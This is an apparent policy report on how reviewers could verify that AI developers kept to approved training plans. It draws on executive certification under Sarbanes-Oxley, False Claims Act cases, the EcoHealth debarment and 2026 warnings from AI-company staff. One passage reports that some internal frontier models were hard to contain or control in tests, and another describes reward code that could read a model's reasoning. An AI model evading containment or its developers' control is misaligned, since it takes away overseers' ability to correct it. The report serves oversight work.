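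Murati was well placed to know what Altman had told her. Her knowledge of what the lawyers had decided was less direct, although asking the general counsel was the right way to find out. By the time of the trial she was running a rival AI company, and her complaints about Altman went well beyond this incident. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes her accusing him of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, she had supported his return in 2023 because she feared that the company would fall apart, which makes it harder to dismiss her testimony as revenge.

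Murati's one-word answer shows that she believed Altman's statement was false, and probably that it was false. It doesn't show that Altman knew this when he made it, since he could have misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer. Messages between Altman, Murati and Kwon from that week would be better evidence of what he knew than anyone's memory years later.

OpenAI's public answers have mostly not addressed what Altman told Murati. In 2024 the company announced that an outside law firm had found that the directors dismissed Altman over a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former employee, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. The jury didn't have to decide what Altman told Murati, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's charitable mission.

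Even a real approval from 2022 would show that OpenAI had followed its procedure, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model was safe. According to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Toner testified that there is no clear-cut way to test whether a model is safe, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

In the example run, an executive could not fool the reviewer about what the reviewer had approved, but staff would be easier to mislead. If a manager told the reinforcement learning team that the reviewer had agreed to let hacking tasks into the run, the engineers would see nothing to report. Toner and Murati both found the problem by checking the claim with a source that could confirm or deny it. Engineers on a training run would need the same opportunity, and the simplest way to provide it would be for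 the reviewer to send the approved plan, and every later change to it, directly to everyone working on the run.

### Resignations and staff warnings in 2026

In the second half of 2026, employees of the leading AI companies spoke publicly about danger far more often than before. Most of what they said was about risk or company culture, and very little was about how a particular model was trained.

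Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote on X that the people building AI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic employee, said Coxon was right, according to a CNN report carried by KSL, *'Gambling with our lives'*. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at under 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superhuman AI under control. He later added that, according to the company's risk report, present models had little chance of gaining such power. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry.

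Hubinger's estimate could be correct even if Anthropic had kept to every term of its training plans. A developer can follow a plan exactly and still build something dangerous, if the plan was too weak or nobody knows how to write a good one. It can also break a plan without doing harm. Such a warning therefore gives a reviewer reason to ask whether the terms were strict enough, but little evidence about whether the developer kept to them.

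David Robinson's resignation essay came somewhat closer to describing broken rules. Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for three and a half years, called the company's culture "broken" in *The Atlantic* on 3 October and argued that AI companies needed safety standards as strict as those for nuclear power plants. He also wrote that safety controls repeatedly failed across the industry, according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

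A reviewer can check whether a control failed, but not whether a culture is broken. To use Robinson's general claim as evidence about one training run, the reviewer would need to know which control failed, on which model and when, and who else saw it. Even then, the failure would be a breach only if the approved plan had required that control. Without those details, the essay is a reason to look harder at OpenAI's next run, since failures are probably more common at a company where experienced safety staff describe them as routine.

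OpenAI's own statements that autumn were more specific. The company said it had delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its safety standards, and had paused training on its most advanced models until it could add more safeguards. If an engineer reported that training had continued, the report would contradict a definite public statement, and an investigator could check the cluster's logs to see who was right.

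On 24 November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

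The public warnings are so general partly because the details are confidential. OpenAI has dropped the exit agreements that once put departing critics' equity at risk, so a former employee can more safely publish an opinion about the company's culture. But to say which reward function broke which rule, they would have to describe confidential work, which an ordinary confidentiality agreement would probably forbid them to share with a newspaper. A reviewer who wants those details will usually have to ask for them privately, through a channel that the agreement can't block.

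## Executive certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

A reviewer can ask a company's leaders to sign a statement covering the whole training run instead of questioning every engineer. Listed companies in the United States have worked under a similar rule since 2002. In February of that year, Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, told Congress that he was not an accountant and had not known of any attempt to hide the company's debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed that July, was meant partly to make this defence harder. It requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to sign two certifications with its annual and quarterly reports, under sections 302 and 906. Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief must sign them too, because the company went public in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*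 (2026).

### The clauses of section 302

Much of section 302 concerns internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's records accurate, such as a rule that a second person must approve every large payment. The section has six clauses in the U.S. Code (2010), and the right-hand column below adapts each to the example training run.

| Clause | What the officer certifies | A version for the example run |
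|---|---|---|
| 1 | I have reviewed this report | I have reviewed the report on the run |
| 2 | Based on my knowledge, it contains no material false statement and no omission that makes it misleading | Based on my knowledge, the same is true of what it states about the five terms |
| 3 | Based on my knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's finances | Based on my knowledge, the compute totals, data lists and pause times fairly present the run |
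| 4 | We are responsible for the internal controls, designed them so that important information reaches us, evaluated them within the past 90 days and reported our conclusions | We did the same for the checks on data, reward code and pauses |
| 5 | We have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in them | We have told the reviewer about failed checks and about anyone who evaded them |
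| 6 | The report states whether the controls changed significantly after we evaluated them | The report lists every change to the checks since we evaluated them |

The words "based on the officer's knowledge" apply only to clauses 2 and 3, where they protect an officer whose subordinates lied or made a mistake. Clauses 4 to 6 mostly describe things the officers did themselves, so an officer who never evaluated the controls can't honestly sign clause 4. The SEC relaxed clause 4 slightly in 2003. Officers may now state that other people designed the controls under their supervision, and the officers evaluate those controls as of the end of the reporting period.

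Suppose an executive had signed the right-hand column while the fault that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 was letting reward code read the model's reasoning. Clause 2 would have been honest, because nobody knew about the fault. To sign clause 4, the executive would have had to ask how the company checked its reward code, and might have learned that nobody was checking all of it. A statement about the checks is also easier for a reviewer to test than a statement about the whole run, because the reviewer can ask to see the evaluation.

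Clause 2 mentions omissions, so it covers statements that are literally true but misleading, like the answer in the *Bronston* case. It would apply to an executive who denied using virology journals but left out the preprint server. Similarly, under clause 3, accounts can follow every accounting standard and still fail to present the company fairly, according to the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put section 302 into effect.

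The rule also sets the exact wording of the certification, which officers may not change even in ways that seem trivial. They also may not have someone else sign for them under a power of attorney, and this ban is still in the current regulations in the eCFR.

### Heavier penalties than perjury

The section 906 certification is shorter. The section, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's condition and results. The certification doesn't mention the signer's knowledge, but the penalties depend on it. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. For an officer who does so "willfully", the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.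 The section doesn't define "willfully", which in criminal law usually means that the person also knew their conduct was unlawful.

Neither certification is an oath or mentions perjury, but the maximum sentence under section 906 is two to four times the five-year maximum for perjury. Congress could therefore set a severe penalty for false signed statements about AI training without requiring anyone to swear to them.

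An executive who honestly believes a false report commits no crime under section 906, but can still lose money under section 304. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonuses and share awards they received, and any profit they made from selling the company's shares, in the 12 months after the false figures came out. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that this applies even to officers who took no part in the misconduct. Since 2023, listed companies have also had to recover excess bonuses from executives after an accounting correction, even when nobody was at fault.

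A no-fault rule of this kind would suit AI training well, because some of the errors found so far were honest mistakes. An executive who stood to lose a year's bonus whenever a run turned out to have broken its plan would have good reason to order someone to read 100 reward inputs, a small effort compared with the possible loss. But once the bonus had been paid, the executive would also have a reason not to look for a breach, so the rule would need an exception for companies that report their own errors.

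### The people and records beneath the signature

No chief executive of a large company can check its accounts personally. The SEC recommended in 2002 that each company set up a committee to decide which information was important enough to disclose. Many companies also ask lower-level managers to sign sub-certifications, statements that the information they supplied is accurate and complete. The act doesn't require these, but as Compliance Week explains, companies adopted them to back up their top executives' signatures. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) describes a survey of 555 finance officials, more than two-thirds of whom already had to certify the information they provided.

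The accounting firm EY and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed 102 public companies for EY's *How sub-certification can strengthen disclosure governance*. *Sub-Certifications Are a Common Practice with Significant Variation* (Ervine, 2026) reports that 92 percent of the companies collected sub-certifications every quarter and 84 percent required them from more than ten employees. The process had weaknesses. Most companies used one form for every department and sent it out after the quarter had ended. Another 44 percent kept the answers separate from the disclosure committee's work, so the committee could approve a report without seeing a doubt that a manager had put in writing.

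With sub-certifications, people with closer knowledge of what happened in the example run would sign. The head of the data team could sign for the filter, the reinforcement learning lead for the environments and reward code, and the engineers on shift for the pauses. Each would need a separate form, since someone who maintains a data filter can't vouch for the length of a pause.

Sub-certifications might also discourage insider reports. In one experiment, participants were less willing to report a superior's fraud when the superior had signed a sub-certification denying it, partly because they felt less personal responsibility. A reviewer who relies on both signatures and reports could reduce this risk by telling staff that a manager's signature doesn't replace their own duty to speak up.

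Under Section 404, the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003) requires a company's managers to assess its financial controls every year and publish the result. The company's outside auditor must attest to that assessment, although smaller listed companies are now exempt from the attestation requirement. Managers can't call the controls effective if they know of a material weakness, meaning a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error in the accounts.

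Auditors had depended on such controls long before 2002. The SEC explains in the same rule that they once tested transactions in detail and later moved to testing samples. They need fewer samples when a control works than when it doesn't. Someone auditing the example run could likewise read a few hundred reward inputs if the developer had a reliable check on new environments, and many thousands if it had none. The SEC also requires companies to keep the signed certification pages for five years, in case prosecutors need them. The equivalent for a training run would be to keep the reward logs and data lists for at least as long as the signed statement.

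Cunningham (2025) argued to Congress that section 404's requirements for auditing controls had become costly and often put process above performance. He said officers' certifications should carry more regulatory weight than "audit boilerplate". He may be right about the cost for many companies, but executives can sign with some confidence partly because other people have tested the records. If nobody has examined a model's reward code, an executive's signature adds little beyond their trust in the team that wrote it.

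### The sworn statements of August 2002

On 27 June 2002, a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered sworn statements from the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 listed companies with revenue above $1.2 billion. Each officer had to swear before a notary that the company's latest annual report and most later filings contained no material false statement or misleading omission. Even this oath began with "To the best of my knowledge" (SEC, *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer*, 2002). Lawyers told Information Age (2002) that a false statement could expose executives to perjury charges as well as civil suits for fraud.

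Officers who couldn't swear to the standard text had to explain why, also under oath. The SEC published every statement and sorted them into those that matched the form exactly and "all others". The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Commission Order No. 4-460* (2002) warned that any change of wording put a statement in the second group, as did a cover letter that tried to qualify it. A reviewer of AI training could copy this design. If every developer signs the same text, an executive who avoids one sentence stands out and has to explain what is wrong with it.

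The deadline was 14 August for 688 of the companies, and more than 95 percent of them certified in time. All the others were already in bankruptcy proceedings or had well-known accounting problems, so investors learned very little from their failure to certify.

Several researchers used these events to test whether investors valued the signatures. They calculated each company's abnormal return, the part of a share's daily movement that general market movements don't explain:

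AR = r − (α + β·rₘ)

Here r is the share's return on the day, rₘ is the return on a market index, and α and β describe how the share usually moves with that index. If a share with α of 0 and β of 1.2 rises by 1.5 percent on a day when the index rises by 1 percent, its abnormal return is 0.3 percent.

*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no significant price reaction among the 688 companies, either when officers certified or, for companies whose officers hadn't, on the day after the deadline. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem said in a university news article by Yeager.

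*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found positive abnormal returns, on average, at companies that certified by the same deadline. The gap between the buying and selling prices of their shares also narrowed, which suggests that outsiders felt less at risk from better-informed traders. Returns were higher at companies that were under investigation, had used Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen, or had booked revenue aggressively.

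*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) covers 42 bank holding companies. Their shares gained an average of 0.3 to 0.6 percent on the day they certified. Hirtle revised the study in 2005, using 40 companies and different return data, and the gain that day fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. But shares in the other banks had also risen on 31 July, when the first two banks certified, perhaps because investors then expected the rest to follow. The gain over both days was 0.85 to 1 percent.

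### Why the results differ

Investors react only to what they didn't expect. Suppose they think a company has a 95 percent chance of certifying and that its shares would be worth 20 percent less if it didn't. The shares then trade about 1 percent below their value after certification (0.05 × 20 percent) and rise by about that much when the company certifies. If investors are 99 percent sure, the gain is only 0.2 percent, which is hard to detect among ordinary daily movements. This would explain why Chang and colleagues found larger returns at companies that investors had reason to doubt. It could also explain Hirtle's result, since outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans and banks can quickly change what they own.

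Chang and colleagues found a positive average and Bhattacharya and colleagues found none, probably because their methods differed, such as in which days they counted and what they used as a benchmark. Expectations don't explain the difference, because the two studies covered many of the same companies. The timing also made the test difficult. Many companies certified within a few days of each other, and shares that move together provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Many companies also filed their quarterly accounts on the day they certified.

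Hirtle tried to address these problems. The 25 largest bank companies outside the order showed no significant gain on the same dates, which makes general good news about banks an unlikely explanation. Fifteen banks that filed their accounts on a different day gained 1 to 1.5 percent. But the larger total depends on counting 31 July, and in the 2003 version of the study the other banks showed no significant gain on that day. The evidence is consistent with a small benefit where investors had real doubts, and little or none elsewhere.

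Share prices can't show whether an executive's certification was truthful, because they reflect what investors believe. A convincing lie would raise the price as much as the truth would, and the price may not change when a true statement confirms what investors already thought. To test truthfulness, researchers need to find out later which certified reports were false.

### Whether company accounts improved

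Company accounts changed after Sarbanes-Oxley passed in 2002, but the changes don't show what the signatures achieved. Cohen, Dey and Lys reported in 2008 that companies' use of accounting adjustments to improve their profits rose until the Act and then fell. Over the same period, managers relied more on business decisions to reach their targets, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions can cost shareholders more than accounting adjustments do, but they leave the accounts technically accurate. A developer under a strict training plan might similarly move a forbidden kind of training to an earlier model or an outside contractor, where the certified statement wouldn't cover it.

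The act also created a new regulator for auditors and strengthened boards' audit committees, while investors and prosecutors were paying more attention to fraud. Nobody has convincingly separated the effect of the signatures from the effects of these other changes. Hirtle found that analysts' forecasts of the certifying banks' earnings varied less in the following year, but called the evidence preliminary. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that, where certification was voluntary, companies whose executives chose to certify were less likely to inflate their earnings. A voluntary signature is therefore informative, but this may be because honest companies were more willing to sign, and the signal disappears once the law requires everyone to sign.

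Rice and Weber carried out a more direct test in 2012. They took companies that had corrected accounting errors caused by faulty internal controls, and checked whether managers had disclosed the faults in their original reports. Only a minority had. In most cases, managers had assessed the controls and missed or concealed a weakness serious enough to produce false accounts. The sample contains only companies whose errors were discovered, so it doesn't show how often a clean assessment is wrong.

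### HealthSouth

Richard Scrushy was the founder and chief executive of HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals. He signed his sworn statement on 14 August 2002, the day of the deadline. It covered the company's annual report for 2001, which gave pre-tax income of $434 million. The SEC later alleged that the true figure was about $9 million.

HealthSouth's finance chief, Weston Smith, signed too. He later testified that he had at first refused because he knew the accounts were false, and that Scrushy and another executive talked him into it. In March 2003 Smith went to prosecutors. He pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification, which was the first conviction under section 906. All five people who had served as HealthSouth's finance chief pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, as did ten other former executives.

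Smith signed a false statement despite the oath, but the oath may have helped to end the fraud. He had to either refuse openly or take a serious personal risk, and seven months after signing he became an insider witness. Asking several people to sign separately gives a reviewer more chances to find someone who will refuse or later change their mind.

In June 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy of all 36 charges. According to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, many lawyers had thought it an ideal case for the new law. One said prosecutors had brought too many charges, which left the jury with a complicated 37-page verdict form. Another said that if the jurors had believed Scrushy knew about the fraud, they would logically have gone on to find that his certification was false. Prosecutors had his signature, but they still had to prove what he knew, and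 much of their evidence came from former colleagues who hoped for lighter sentences. In 2009 a state judge in a shareholder suit, where the standard of proof is lower, found that Scrushy had known of the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

A reviewer can make that kind of proof easier by recording what the signer has been told. If the example developer's chief executive signed a list of the briefings, test results and staff complaints they had read, they would find it much harder to claim later that nobody had mentioned the skipped pause.

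### How rarely the SEC enforces certifications

The SEC can bring civil cases over false section 302 certifications without proving a crime, but it seldom does. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, examined two decades of enforcement and called it "nearly nonexistent" for the chiefs of S&P 500 companies. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they count fewer than two dozen certification cases against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024. The SEC brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 and 2024 alone.

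Nearly all the certification cases involved smaller companies, and false certification was usually an extra charge in a fraud case. Steinberg and Steinberg found what appears to be the only case based solely on a knowingly false certification. They found none based solely on a negligent one, although they read the rule as covering negligence.

These low numbers don't prove that executives lie freely, because the SEC can usually charge an executive who knowingly signed false accounts with fraud, and the certification charge then adds little. The requirement may also deter people, but Dyck and colleagues estimate that about one in ten large companies commits securities fraud in an average year, which makes deterrence hard to accept as the main reason. The clearest gap is that an executive who signs without asking questions has little reason to fear a case based on the signature alone. Such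 carelessness is probably the most likely source of a false statement about a training run.

An AI regulator might do better to penalise a missing evaluation than a false conclusion. Records can show whether someone read the reward inputs before the executive signed. Penalising a false conclusion could require proving that the executive knew one of hundreds of environments was faulty, and the HealthSouth trial shows that such a case can fail.

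### Experiments on signing and swearing

A signature might also work without any threat, by making people think about honesty. In a famous 2012 paper, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman claimed that people reported more truthfully if they signed at the top of a form before filling it in, rather than at the bottom afterward. Their largest test used data from a car insurer whose customers could lower their premiums by understating how far they had driven. Customers who signed first appeared to report about 10 percent more miles. Several government agencies moved the signature line on their forms.

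In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues published six new experiments, with nearly 5,800 participants, that failed to replicate the finding. The following year, three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. In those records, as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021. In 2023 Data Colada also presented evidence of tampering in one of the paper's laboratory experiments.

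All of these experiments compared signing early with signing late, so their failure doesn't mean a signature has no effect. A much larger study by Zickfeld and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, compared people who swore an honesty oath with people who didn't. The researchers tested 21 oaths, proposed and selected by specialists, on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in an online game, reported their income for tax, and could keep more by under-reporting it.

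Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved honesty, raising tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect. Neither specialists nor members of the public could predict which oaths would work best, though the specialists came closer. The wording evidently matters, so a regulator writing an oath for AI executives should test several versions before choosing one.

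The game differs from a corporate certification in ways that probably make its results too optimistic. Participants who lied did so for small sums and on their own behalf, with no colleagues pressing them to sign. They also took the oath before deciding whether to cheat, but an executive certifies a training run after it has ended, when honesty may mean admitting a breach that can't be undone. A promise by team leads, made before the run starts, to log every departure from the plan would match the game more closely. Everyone in the game also knew their true income, whereas an executive may not know about a fault in the reward code.

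## Certified compliance in federally funded research and contracts

The SEC rarely brings a case over a false Sarbanes-Oxley certification alone. But the False Claims Act lets an employee go to court, without waiting for an agency to act, when their organisation makes a false certification to get federal money. Congress passed the Act in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union army.

### How a certification becomes a false claim

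A case under the act usually goes like this:

1. An agency attaches a condition to a grant or contract, and the recipient certifies that it meets the condition.
2. The recipient asks for payment. If the certification is false, the request can count as a false claim, even if the recipient delivered the goods or did the research.
3. An insider who knows this files a qui tam suit on the government's behalf. The complaint stays secret at first, so that the Justice Department can investigate it.
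4. The Justice Department decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the insider can continue alone.
5. A defendant that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The insider receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government took over, and 25 to 30 percent if it didn't.

The defendant must have acted "knowingly", but the act defines this to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An executive who signs without asking questions is therefore at more risk than under section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which punishes only signers who know the report is false. A careful signer who makes an honest mistake isn't liable.

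The false statement must also be material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. According to Mondaq's *New NIH Certification Requirement May Pose Increased FCA Risk*, the defendant must also have known that it was material. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about unlicensed staff at a mental health clinic, the Supreme Court called the materiality test demanding. If an agency keeps paying after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence that the condition was not material.

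Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the year to September 2025, the most ever, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments also reached a record $6.8 billion, but The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that this total includes judgments still under appeal, one of them for $1.6 billion.

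A precise certification makes such a suit much easier because it gives insiders a definite statement to contradict. An engineer can't readily disprove that a developer "follows responsible training practices", but a single log file could disprove a certification that the developer's reward code never receives the model's reasoning.

The act applies only to public money, so it would cover the example run only if a federal contract or grant made the plan's terms a condition of payment. Suppose an agency paid $50 million to use the model on those terms, and a court treated the whole price as the government's loss. The developer would owe $150 million before penalties, and an engineer whose case the government took over would receive between $22.5 million and $37.5 million. The court might find a far smaller loss if the model did everything the agency wanted. The act protects contractors as well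 as employees from retaliation, so it could cover some of the outside testers whom SB 53 leaves out.

### Two false cybersecurity scores

Agencies can't see from outside whether a contractor has secured its network, just as a reviewer can't see what data a reward function has used. Defence contractors that hold sensitive information must put in place 110 security controls from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. Most have assessed themselves and sent the Defense Department a score. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing control, and the lowest possible score is −203.

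MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, meaning it had lost 252 of a possible 313 points, not six. MORSECORP left the old score in the government's system for another 11 months and corrected it only after receiving a subpoena, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. By then its head of security, Kevin Berich, had already sued, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The company admitted the facts about its scores, and Berich received $851,000, or 18.5 percent of the settlement.

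The consultant's finding made this case unusually easy to prove. The score of 104 might have been an honest error in 2021, but the company could hardly claim to believe it after July 2022. A reviewer of AI training could create the same kind of evidence by requiring developers to keep every internal audit and to correct a certified statement within, say, 30 days of learning it was wrong.

In the second case, the Georgia Institute of Technology reported a campus-wide cybersecurity score of 98 in December 2020. The Justice Department alleged that no campus-wide computer system existed and that the score described a "fictitious" one. It also alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research had no antivirus software until December 2021. Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, former members of the university's cybersecurity team, filed suit in 2022, and the government took over part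 of the case two years later. The case settled without a court ruling on the allegations. Craig and Koza received $201,250, or 23 percent of the settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*.

The Health Care Compliance Association's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) calls the sum surprisingly small. It may be small because the government received the research it had paid for, which makes its loss hard to calculate. A developer could make the same argument if its model worked well but had been trained in a forbidden way.

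Georgia Tech's score allegedly didn't apply to any system that held the sensitive information. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by checking only its standard reward code and then certifying the whole training run, even if some teams had written their own reward code. The certification should therefore name the environments and checkpoints it covers.

Security staff started both suits. MORSECORP settled more than two years after Berich sued, and the Georgia Tech case lasted three years. An engineer who sued over the example run would probably see the model released, and perhaps replaced, before the case ended. Because the complaint would be secret, a private auditor might also never hear about the breach.

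An inspection can expose a false score without an insider. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect 110, but a Defense Department audit in 2024 found that its true score was negative, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). The department has since begun to require more assessments, some by outsiders, and more signed statements. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that the Justice Department doesn't think it has to show that anyone hacked the contractor. By that reasoning, a developer that lied to a federal customer about its virology filter could be liable even if the model had never helped anyone make a pathogen.

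### The secure-software attestation form

The federal government also tried a standard signed form for companies that sell it software. After an executive order in 2021, the standards agency NIST listed secure development practices. The White House budget office (OMB) then told agencies to get attestations that their vendors followed NIST's guidance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The practices included building software in protected environments and checking it for vulnerabilities. Like a model's training method, these practices are hard to verify from the finished product.

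The White House approved the common form for secure software attestation in March 2024. On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement to use it, arguing that the requirement had kept agencies from designing checks suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* quotes OMB's director, Russell Vought, calling the process "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still use the form.

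Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the standard already and produce the records as part of its work. That is probably true of large software companies, but less so of small vendors starting from nothing. Vought's other criticism, "unproven", is harder to answer, because the form was mandatory for less than two years and nobody seems to have measured whether the companies that signed it wrote safer software.

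Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) notes that OMB ended the attestation requirement with a four-paragraph memo. OMB could do this because its own earlier memos had created the duty to collect the attestation form. A similar duty for AI developers would be harder to remove if a legislature wrote it into law.

### EcoHealth Alliance and the growth limit

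Pathogen research offers a closer parallel to an approved training plan. EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from animals to people, won a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2014 to study bat coronaviruses. It passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Later in 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make certain viruses more dangerous.

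In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether its plan to combine parts of different coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth replied that the work was very unlikely to create a dangerous virus, and offered to stop if one of the combined viruses grew much better than expected. NIH let the work go ahead, but the grant required EcoHealth to stop experiments with any combined virus that grew more than one log (ten times) better than its parent strain, and to send NIH the data.

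Even this numerical limit was open to interpretation. *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), a decision by the US health department (HHS), records that NIH mistakenly left the condition out of the 2017 grant notice. The 2018 version compared the virus with wild strains instead of its parent strain, and it required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately but did not require it to stop. Neither version specified how to measure growth, in which tissue, or how many days after infection. Anyone certifying compliance would have had to decide which version they meant and what it required.

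EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due on 30 September 2019 but arrived on 3 August 2021. One figure showed an experiment that may have exceeded the growth limit, and EcoHealth had not given NIH the notice that the grant required. EcoHealth said the report was late because NIH's online system had locked it out. NIH's logs showed no lockout and recorded EcoHealth using the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. In an October 2021 email, EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, wrote instead that EcoHealth had assumed it no longer needed to file the report because NIH had renewed the grant.

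NIH had issued the renewal in July 2019, two months before the report was due. EcoHealth's staff told congressional investigators that NIH had never asked for the missing report, and the health department's inspector general later faulted both organisations for poor monitoring. A reviewer who approves a developer's next training run before receiving the report on the last one would give up a simple way to make sure the report arrives.

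EcoHealth also denied failing to report the experiment. Daszak said it was the same as one in the fourth-year report, which NIH received in 2018. NIH's experts compared the two descriptions and concluded that they were more likely to be different experiments. In November 2021 NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files, which might have settled the matter.

EcoHealth didn't have the notebooks, because the Wuhan institute had done the work. Daszak forwarded NIH's letter to the institute. He had also phoned his collaborator there, Shi Zhengli, who assured him that the experiments were the same. NIH never received the notebooks. It also discovered that EcoHealth's agreement with the institute lacked a federally required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records.

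In 2023, the health department debarred the Wuhan institute, excluding it from federal funding for ten years. The department suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. EcoHealth dismissed Daszak the following January and offered to accept an independent monitor, open an ethics hotline and stop all work on recombinant viruses. The department decided these changes had come too late to be convincing and debarred EcoHealth for five years.

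The decision was based on EcoHealth's reporting, records and honesty, not on a finding that its work had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Democratic staff on the House committee that investigated EcoHealth concluded that it had not caused the pandemic, but they too questioned its honesty.

Nobody outside Wuhan can now say with confidence whether the experiment was new. If NIH had asked Daszak to certify that it wasn't new, he could have signed sincerely, relying on what Shi had told him. An AI executive would be in a similar position if an outside firm had built some of the training environments and kept the logs.

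### The unreported infection at Texas A&M

Texas A&M University had the records on site, but officials didn't report what was in them. On 9 February 2006, a laboratory worker there helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* bacteria into an airborne mist. Some of the bacteria apparently entered her eyes while she was cleaning the chamber. The bacteria cause brucellosis, a disease with flu-like symptoms that can damage the nervous system. Federal rules required the university to report the exposure immediately to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

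CDC inspectors happened to visit 13 days later. According to GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, testimony by Congress's audit agency, the inspectors noted 47 departures from the rules but could not have known about the infection, because the worker didn't know yet. She fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and a state laboratory confirmed brucellosis in April. She told the university, which didn't report it to the CDC.

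In November 2006 GAO investigators visited and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a dangerous pathogen. All the key officials who knew about the case were at the meeting, and none mentioned it. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, made the case public in April 2007 after obtaining the university's documents. GAO says the group requested them under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* describes a request under Texas law, which is more likely, because the federal act doesn't apply to a state university.

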